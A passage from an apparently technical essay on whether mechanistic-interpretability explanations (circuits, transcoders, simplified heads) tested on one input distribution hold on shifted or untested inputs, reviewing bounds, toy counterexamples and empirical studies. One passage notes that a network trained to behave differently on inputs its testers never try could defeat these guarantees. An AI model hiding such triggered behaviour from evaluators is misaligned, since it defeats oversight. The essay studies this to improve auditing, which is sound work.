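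Even with matched replacements, the indirect-object inputs on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and then Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The full model outputs "Stephen", but the circuit outputs "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit outputs the giver's name, which is the mistake the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

By Markov's inequality, a mean disagreement of 0.59 nats means that up to 11% of the pairs could have disagreed by 5.34 nats or more, but only about 0.01% did. So for this circuit the sampled percentiles are far more informative than the average, as long as the inputs keep coming from P.

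The greater-than circuit held up well. In the harsher version of the test, its worst cases paired a late year such as 1694, which few two-digit endings can follow, with a source ending in 01, which nearly all endings can follow. That pattern could have been predicted, and in the ten worst cases the circuit's top answer still matched the model's.

For the indirect-object circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the object in the worst inputs was often romantic, and they suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit might become active only in romantic contexts. The object was a kiss, a necklace or a ring in eight of the ten worst matched cases. It was a basketball in the other two, and also in four of the ten worst cases of the harsher version. The dataset contained only eight objects, so the pattern is suggestive at best, and the researchers did not identify a mechanism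 behind it.

Later work supports the suspicion that one task can involve several mechanisms. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the sentence template largely determined which circuit they found. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Models trained to have few non-zero weights, in the hope of more compact circuits, also used different circuits for different templates. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, so some tasks are more uniform than others. But the number of possible templates is unlimited, and a sample of prompts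 from a few of them can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the rest.

### A second network that agrees on every tested input

A simple construction shows that this problem isn't specific to any score or circuit. Suppose an explanation is valid for a network M on a set of n inputs. Each input also carries a serial number from 1 to n, which M ignores. A second network, M⁺, gives the same output as M when the serial number is at most n, but adds 1 to M's output when the number is higher. The explanation is just as valid for M⁺ on the original n inputs, and it is wrong by 1 on every input with a higher number.

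M⁺ need not be an exotic network. Two ReLU units are enough, because

ReLU(i − n) − ReLU(i − n − 1)

is 0 for every whole number i up to n and 1 for every whole number above it. Both units output 0 on all the original inputs, so ablation can't detect them there, as with the dormant unit in the tiny network. The argument works for any explanation and any limited set of inputs, however large the set and however thorough the tests.

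The construction shows that a conclusion about untested inputs needs some assumption besides the score. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, likewise say that nobody can bound a classifier's error on a new distribution without assumptions. The construction doesn't suggest that training produces networks like M⁺. The same argument could be made against any empirical science, since a law of physics that fits every observation to date might fail tomorrow. Physicists accept the law anyway because they have background reasons to think that the laws of nature don't depend on the date.

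A researcher could add a condition to the explanation, such as "the output is g(x) as long as t is at most 1". But a researcher who has only the score doesn't know that t matters, so they can't state that condition.

### Assumptions that restore a bound

The simplest assumption is that P and Q overlap, because this makes W finite. But W can still be very large for long texts. If Q makes each successive token at most 10% more likely than P does, the ratio for a 100-token text can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

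Researchers can create overlap by including draws from Q in P. If those draws make up a tenth of P, no input can be more than ten times as common in Q as in P, so the ratio bound for Q is 0.7 when ε is 0.07. This is realistic for everyday use after release if usage doesn't change much, but not for inputs that nobody can sample in advance, such as those mentioning an event that hasn't happened yet or a phrase known only to an attacker.

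Smoothness can also limit r on untested inputs, but the limit may be far from zero. If r changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs, then r on a new input is at most its value on the nearest tested input plus L times the distance between them. In the tiny network, L is 10 and the nearest tested value to t = 2 is at best t = 1, so the limit is 10, which is exactly the true disagreement.

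For large networks, the provable L tends to be too large to be useful. If each of 24 layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the guarantee for the whole network is only that the difference grows by no more than a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Distance is also a poor guide for text, since changing one word can change the right answer, and the template results suggest that even rephrasing can change the circuit. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a looser condition, algorithmic robustness, which divides the inputs into regions and requires only that the loss vary little within each. But the sampling error grows with the number of regions, and there is no estimate for a region without tested inputs. Proofs can do better on small regions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that circuits checked only on sampled inputs were substantially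 less robust across such a region than circuits with a proof.

Domain-adaptation theory, which studies how a classifier trained on one distribution performs on another, restricts the functions instead. Let H be a class of two-way classifiers that includes both the model and the explanation. For every pair of functions in H, compare how often the two disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q, and let D be the largest difference for any pair. Then

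disagreement rate on Q ≤ disagreement rate on P + D

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* states this bound with D equal to half the HΔH-divergence. The bound is never looser than the one using total variation, because it counts only the differences between P and Q that functions in H can detect. It also suits explanations unusually well, because it concerns how much two functions disagree with each other and does not involve the correct answers.

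H is hard to choose. M and M⁺ agree on all the original inputs and can disagree on all the others, so if H contains both, D can be 1 and the bound sets no useful limit. To get one, a researcher has to exclude networks like M⁺ from H, but the researcher wanted to find out whether the model is such a network. A rich class also makes D hard to estimate. The survey's formula for the sampling error uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible pattern of labels. For a VC dimension of 100 million, a little below the number of parameters in GPT-2 small, reducing the error in the estimated HΔH-divergence to 0.1 would take about ten trillion inputs from each distribution.

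Rosenfeld and Garg describe bounds of this kind as usually vacuous in practice and replace them with a narrower assumption. They keep the classifier fixed and train a simple "critic" on its internal features, rewarding it for agreeing with the classifier on the old distribution and disagreeing on the new one. They then assume that the true labels depart from the classifier no more than this critic does:

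error on Q ≤ error on P + (critic's disagreement on Q − critic's disagreement on P) + a sampling term

On many image benchmarks, the resulting limit held almost every time, and it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by 70%. The method's main weakness is the search for the critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training objectives used in this and related work can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data, which would make the limit too low. The paper's corrected objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases tested.

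To apply the method to an explanation, a researcher would replace the classifier with the explanation and the true labels with the model's outputs. But the method needs a sample of inputs from Q, and a researcher who has one can simply run the model and the explanation on it and measure r. Missing labels are the central problem in domain adaptation, but here running the model produces them. The method doesn't help with the hard cases, the inputs that nobody has, because without them there is nothing to train the critic on.

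The assumption also becomes less plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it partly by arguing that the true labels are fixed and nobody chose them to make the classifier fail. The same is probably true of most networks and their explanations, but it may not be true of a network that somebody trained to behave differently on inputs its testers would never try.

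## Explanations that match the output but misdescribe the computation

M⁺ matches its explanation on every tested input and differs from it elsewhere. An explanation can also be wrong about the tested inputs themselves, even with a residual of zero, if it reaches the right output by steps that the network doesn't take. For example, many sorting algorithms return the same list, so you can't tell from the list alone which one ran. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls an explanation mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original model. Olah worries that a replacement that uses different steps may behave differently on new inputs.

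### Credit for the wrong input

The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model copies x₁ to an intermediate variable, x₃, and then copies x₃ to the output, so x₂ has no effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal on every tested input, so the only tested cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

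The explanation that the model copies x₂ to x₃ and x₃ to the output is false, but it passes the formal test of causal abstraction, the theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The post's version of the test overwrites the intermediate variable in the explanation, makes the matching change in the model, and checks that the two still agree. When the input is (0, 0) and the intermediate variable is set to 1, both output 1. They also agree on the other combinations.

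At (1, 0) the explanation predicts 0, but the model outputs 1. The same mechanism produces the output at (1, 0) and at (1, 1), and the explanation is wrong about the cause in both cases. This model has no dormant mechanism, unlike the tiny network with the extra unit.

Replacing x₂ with its value from another input, while leaving x₁ alone, would expose the mistake, because the output never changes. But this works only because it creates the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the tested inputs don't include. In a language model, a researcher would first have to suspect that two features of the text occurred together, and then find a way to change one without the other.

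One commenter objected that a narrow explanation is still useful if it states when it holds, because models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs and fail on adversarial ones. Here the condition would be x₁ = x₂. The post's author agreed that the predictions are correct under this condition, but did not agree that the explanation describes the mechanism well, even on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

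The reply seems right, since x₂ doesn't cause the output on those inputs either. As with t in the tiny network, a researcher can state the condition only after noticing that it matters.

### A data point that only the transcoder memorised

Olah's own example concerns transcoders. The simplest kind reads the input of a single MLP and learns to predict its output. For the original, Olah used a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

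yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned almost exactly the two units per number that the original has.

Olah then made a small share of the training data, 5%, consist of one repeated list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

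This feature activates on p and outputs p, whereas the original treats p like any other list. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also stopped activating on p.

The cause is the training penalty on active features, which keeps transcoders readable. The original's method needs three active features on p, while the memorised version needs one. Olah found that neither repetition nor the penalty alone produces memorised features, and that the amount of memorisation depends on the product of the two.

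For example, let λ = 2 and b = 5, and suppose no other feature is active near p. On p itself, the sum is 3 and the feature outputs ReLU(6 − 5) = 1 in each of the first three places, which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.8, the sum falls to 2.8 and the feature outputs 0.6 in all three places, whereas the original outputs 0.8, 1 and 1.

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature has a 2 in all nine positions, as if every output depended on all three inputs. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences to the training loss:

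‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the example this is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27, although the output error on p is 0. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. The penalty eliminated the memorising feature, but the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

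Jacobian matching would also resolve the two-input puzzle if the inputs could vary continuously, because the output changes with x₁ but not x₂. But it tests only small changes around the inputs in the data, so it would miss the tiny network's dormant unit, whose gradient is 0 on P.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and describes two further problems. First, a transcoder could get the right derivatives through a loophole, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are so weakly active that they largely avoid the penalty. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron serves several features, and the Jacobian contains small entries that are only by-products of this sharing.

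### Transcoders trained on language models

In real models, a transcoder's Jacobian is a poor match for that of the MLP it replaces. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the two in an 18-layer language model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, and the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. The match is poor partly because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond to many more. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features with a small number of linear transformations that switch on and off, which improved the match at the same level of sparsity.

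On addition problems, the transcoders trained by Lindsey and colleagues learned lookup features for single facts, such as that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation handles many sums. Lindsey and colleagues think the lookup description is accurate in a sense but misses important structure.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures the mismatch in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of responses. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy a single neuron of the original MLP. Those features scored about 0.3 on their own, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features were also less likely to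 reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

In a second comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a transcoder against a replacement that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons for each token and adds a trained linear correction. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but the other replacement kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of a transcoder's gain in accuracy therefore comes from reproducing structure that the model's predictions don't depend on, and a replacement can leave a smaller residual in the MLP's output yet preserve those predictions less well.

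Sharing between neurons would lower the 0.3 figure even for a good explanation, and the study tested only tiny changes, not larger interventions, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the transcoder is wrong. Some features clearly respond to something real even though they match no neuron. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that activated on the phrase, and almost none of the phrases had a neuron that did. It is less clear whether the model itself uses such features.

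### A lookup table in place of two steps

Cross-layer transcoders, the type that Ameisen and colleagues used for attribution graphs, have an additional way to go wrong. A feature that reads the model's state at one layer can write to the outputs of all later layers, so it can jump over computation in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network built by hand to compute

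(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible cases. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a XOR b and c XOR d are both true.

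With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 cases using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four features each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and output the correct values of e through i directly. The other four handled cases in which one of the XORs is false. The resulting circuit runs straight from the inputs to the answer, but in the real network the answer depends on e through h. Ablating the second-layer neuron stops the network from computing the expression.

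The training objective favours this shortcut. The sparsity penalty on a feature depends on the norm of its concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes with equal strength to four layers therefore incurs √4 = 2 times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Once a feature is active in an early layer, having it also write the results of later layers adds less penalty than using separate features for them.

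Experiments on language models were consistent with this. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two types also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the single-layer explanation, general features for present-tense verbs contributed to the answer, and changing those features made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same change pushed the output towards other "-ing" words, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer explanation was closer to pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer explanation might be correct, but the successful intervention on the invented licence favours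 the single-layer one.

### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

One reader of this work replied that an unfaithful explanation matters only insofar as it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1. A simplified lookup table is enough for this. Take four units of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one unit for each choice of signs. Their sum equals i in all 16 cases. But at a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network has e = 2 and g = h = 0, so i = 1, while all four lookup units output 0.

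Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the Boolean network, answered that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would misdescribe the other.

Lange is right about the definition. If 1 and −1 are the only possible inputs, the lookup table will never give a wrong output, but it still mispredicts the effects of editing the network. It implies that the second-layer neuron contributes nothing of its own, although removing it destroys the behaviour.

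The reader's standard is the relevant one for the claim about Q, because an auditor wants to know what the model will do on new inputs. But the auditor usually can't run the comparison on all of Q, and a correct account of the steps is one of the few reasons to expect agreement on untested inputs. It doesn't guarantee agreement, since an account of g that is right in every step still leaves out the dormant unit.

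### Matching the internal state after every step

Olah also gives a counterargument. A single-layer transcoder starts from the model's true internal state and has to predict the true state one step later, rather than replacing the whole model at once. A sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every operation would probably have to use the same algorithm. An explanation that matches the original after each step therefore has much less room to differ from it than one that only matches the final output.

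The Boolean network supports this. Transcoders confined to one layer each had to reproduce e through h after the first layer and i after the second, and they learned the network's actual two-step computation. The second transcoder could also have read a through d, which the network carries forward unchanged, but it used only e through h. So matching the states after each layer made the correct computation easy to find but didn't guarantee it.

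The argument doesn't apply to the absolute-value model because that model has only one step. The transcoder's starting and finishing states are both correct on p, but it differs from the model in how it gets from one to the other. A step in a language model leaves much more room for such differences, since each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has about 10,000 neurons working in parallel.

The cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean example is an exception to the sorting argument for a different reason. It matches the network's state after each of the two layers, but it computes the second state from the original inputs instead of from the first state. The argument requires each state to be computed from the one before it, which isn't guaranteed when connections skip layers.

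Smaller steps and a ban on skipping would deal with both examples, but researchers would still be comparing states only on the inputs they tested. If every test list is already sorted, bubble sort and insertion sort leave identical memory after every operation because neither moves anything. Similarly, in the two-input puzzle, computing x₃ from either x₁ or x₂ gives the correct value on both tested inputs. Step-by-step matching is much better evidence when the inputs are varied enough that different algorithms pass through different states.

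### How many explanations fit a tiny network

The toy models show that a wrong explanation can pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted how many explanations pass in networks small enough to check every one. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two slightly noisy inputs.

The researchers first tested every circuit that could be made by removing neurons and connections, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

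They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate values. They tested each assignment of values to neurons by overwriting the neurons with their activations from another input. An assignment passed only if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 assignments that passed, including some for each algorithm.

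Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each gate. Less varied training data increased the number of perfect circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

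The totals overstate how many different explanations there are. For one network, the paper lists every assignment that passed, and two of the four successful algorithms use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for "A and B" or for the opposite. But other assignments for the same network place "A or B" in different neurons, so they differ in where the computation happens.

Some multiplicity is also unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation can't be unique because it depends on the chosen level of detail, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tried to exclude such harmless differences by fixing the kind of explanation in advance, but its discussion grants that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation predicts well.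 The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Physicists can prove that these two always agree, but nobody has such a proof for two circuits that agree on a sample of prompts.

Counting every possible explanation is impossible in a language model, but *Explanation Multiplicity* sampled them in GPT-2 small. It varied seven choices in a circuit analysis, including the search method, the ablation and the performance measure, and tested combinations of published options on the indirect-object task. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

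A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, such as whether the model relies mainly on early or late layers and whether the circuit is small or spread out. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) credited the early layers, and the next most common (28%) credited the late ones. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits, the statements still named different layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough to identify a single account of it.

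### Known mechanisms that lose to worse circuits

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tested whether the true mechanism gets the best score among many candidates. It used ten models from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose computations are known because they were specified, and four tasks for which researchers had already published circuits in ordinary language models.

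The researchers altered each known circuit by replacing anywhere from a single connection to 75% of the circuit with the same number of connections from outside it. They scored every circuit for faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence from the full model. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always with resampling ablation. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the full model less often.

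For the ten InterpBench models, comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one came out as follows:

| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Misranked comparisons, lowest to highest task | Largest average loss of agreement on any task |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0% to 9.3% | 0.34 percentage points |
| Mean | 0% to 15.6% | 2.28 percentage points |
| Zero | 0% to 77.2% | 61.29 percentage points |

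The worst loss came from a task on which the known circuit agreed with the model 99.89% of the time. Zero ablation misranked 72% of comparisons on that task, ranking altered circuits above the nearly perfect known one, and the higher-ranked circuit was on average 61 points worse. Resampling rarely misranked circuits on the same task, and the resulting loss was almost zero.

Most of the severe failures therefore come from the choice of ablation, and resampling avoids the worst of them. But the behavioural test also used resampling, which favours the resampling score. Resampling also did less well at choosing between circuits that automated methods had found in the four ordinary language-model tasks. It misranked 13% to 24% of pairs of these circuits, depending on the method, though the average loss was only about one to two points.

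The proposed explanation is that ablation not only removes what lies outside the circuit but also changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with the replacement values. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes success easier. In 60 pairs, however, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

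*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* acknowledges that "worse" here means worse at reproducing the model's answers, and that a circuit can reproduce them without containing the actual mechanism. On one InterpBench task in the study, an automated method found 30 different circuits of the same size as the known one. Their agreement with the full model averaged 100%, compared with 97.78% for the known circuit. A researcher choosing by agreement on held-out prompts would have preferred any of the 30 to the computation specified for the model. None of them is identical to the known circuit, though they may share many of its connections.

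## Circuits and simplified models tested on shifted inputs

Researchers who can sample from Q can score an explanation on both P and Q and compare the results. Several groups have done this with shifts they built themselves. Explanations that did well on P often did worse on Q, though some held up. One group used mechanisms found on P to predict which of a model's answers on Q would be wrong.

### Nested brackets

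Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model has to predict the next closing bracket, so it must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "( [ ] {", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be "}".

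In the trained models, an attention head in the first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and a head in the second layer uses that depth to attend to the correct opening bracket. Where a head attends depends on how a query vector from the current position compares with key vectors from earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head by keeping only the directions in which its keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings, and then ran the model with the simplified head in place.

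With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns no deeper than those in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. The simplification kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original used. The simplified head tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one.

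However, the familiar patterns were an unusually easy test. They were at most 30 symbols long, because longer patterns almost never recur. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the training distribution, nearly all of the strings had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as on long strings with new patterns. The high score came from a sample much narrower than the training distribution, and an ordinary random sample from that distribution would have exposed the failure.

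Strings nested more than ten deep were a real departure from the training distribution, and the original model's accuracy fell to about 75% on them. Another simplification, one-hot attention, makes the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. It matched the original closely on every other test set but erred in the opposite direction on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On those strings, the original head sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still spread enough over other positions to make the prediction wrong. One-hot attention prevents these mistakes by removing the spread.

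### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified each attention head in turn. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and names already used in the function than for spaces and keywords, which probably depend more on nearby text.

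Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. This head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Agreement of 75% is already poor, so this head is weak evidence about explanations with small residuals. The average gap across all heads is more relevant, and it was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

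Some shifts made no difference. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a separate task, models turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplifications worked as well as before when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, but slightly worse when the sequences were longer.

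### Why the error can go either way

A simplification fitted to data keeps whatever varies most in that data. Suppose a head uses two features, with variances of 1 and 0.0001 on P. Dropping the second keeps 99.99% of the variance. If both features have a variance of 1 on Q, the same simplification keeps only half. The simplified model then does worse than the original on Q because it omits part of what drives the behaviour there. The alternative mechanism in this case is a finer detail of the mechanism that the researchers thought they had explained, rather than a separate circuit.

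One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data. It replaces an imprecise computation with the exact rule that the computation approximates. The two agree until the imprecision starts to cause mistakes, and then the rule does better. A verbal explanation such as "this head attends to the most recent unmatched bracket" has the same flaw. Errors in this direction are more dangerous for anyone relying on the explanation, because it predicts success on inputs where the model fails.

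Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on some data from Q might reduce the gap in some cases. But a feature can strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the variance, so the simplification may miss it even when the sample is well chosen.

### Circuits moved between versions of a task

Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in small models, while Rai and colleagues tested whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks and compared pairs of versions that differ in one respect, such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object the question is about. For each version, they searched for a circuit using 600 prompts, kept 5% of the model's connections, and tested the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from every version it was paired with.

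To judge whether a circuit found on version A transfers to version B, they compared it with the circuit found on B itself, using the same prompts:

shortfall = score on B of B's circuit − score on B of A's circuit

Some shortfall could arise by chance from the choice of test prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a version's 200 test prompts, scored that version's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the value that 95% of these differences stay below, and its median was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' floors. By task, the totals already given for the 136 pairs break down as follows:

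| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the largest drops, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first of eight objects scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The paper's main text gives this circuit's score on first-object questions as 0.93, but the full results give it as 0.80. The 0.93 is the score of the circuit found on eighth-object questions when tested on those same questions. On eighth-object questions, the first-object circuit therefore scored 0.53 lower than it had on first-object questions and 0.66 lower than the eighth-object circuit.

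Most pairs transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that the circuit that transfers may contain everything the other one needs and more, or that the two may be different mechanisms with some shared parts. An example from Llama-3.1-8B fits the first explanation. A circuit found on indirect-object sentences with three people scored 0.98 both on those sentences and on sentences with two people, while the circuit found on two-person sentences scored only 0.57 on three-person ones. If harder versions of a task tend to give more complete circuits, researchers who want a circuit to generalise should search on the hardest version they have.

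A one-way result can also mean that the search found a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of three objects scored 0.41 on those lists, while the circuit found on lists of four scored 0.90 on them. The three-object circuit also fell short on lists of four, by 0.47 to 0.73, so the pair counts as one-way. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it reflects variation in the test prompts but not in the search. Two searches on separate halves of the same version's data gave circuits that shared 58% of their combined connections. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for one-way pairs and 45% for pairs that transferred neither way. In the first two groups, much of the difference between circuits may therefore come from the search rather than the task.

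The counts also don't distinguish small failures from large ones. Two of the five addition pairs are one-way, yet no addition circuit scored below 0.90 on any version. The noise floors there were so low that a shortfall of about three points could count as a failure, so not all of the 86 one-way results are serious failures. Only a score that is too low can fail. A circuit found on questions about the fourth object passed on questions about the first with a score of 1.35, which is a poor match to the model, so not all of the 43 two-way successes are close matches.

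One remedy is to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on the particular sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete random examples from the data, search for a circuit again, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if more than a share τ of the searches include it. If each example has a probability p of being deleted, the decision to keep the component is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

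r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. On four sets of images that differed from the ordinary ones, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than circuits found in the usual way. The guarantee covers only a few edits to the sample, a far smaller change than a new distribution, so the improvement on shifted images is an experimental result. It is still useful because it suggests that instability on P is a warning sign about Q.

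### Predicting wrong answers from known causal variables

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report the main positive result in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether mechanisms that other researchers had described on ordinary inputs could predict which of a model's answers on shifted inputs would be correct. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

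Their best method is called counterfactual simulation. For the indirect-object task, the proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the right name was listed first or second. The method then works like this:

1. Find where the model stores the variable. Using pairs of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, a training procedure looks for a set of directions in the activations such that copying them from one prompt to the other changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. For this task, Huang and colleagues used 256 directions in layers 9 to 12.
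2. Run the model on the new prompt, note its answer, and save its activations along those directions. If it answers with the name listed first, the variable should be "first".
3. Run the model on an ordinary prompt that it is known to answer correctly, and overwrite the same directions with the saved values. If that prompt lists Anna and then Tom, the model should now answer "Anna", even if the right answer was "Tom".
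4. Repeat this with many ordinary prompts. The score is the share of them on which the model gives the predicted name.

A high score means the stored variable matches the model's answer on the new prompt and still works in ordinary contexts. A low score suggests the model reached its answer in some other way, so the method predicts the answer is wrong. For tasks whose answers are hard to parse, another version uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of counting matches.

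Huang and colleagues measured success with the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared the method with two kinds of baseline: the probability that the model gave to its own answer, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Over five tasks with two shifts each, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines and did best in eight of the ten tests. Seven of the ten are shown here, with the best of four confidence measures for each:

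| Task | Shift | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which country is a city in? | Template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
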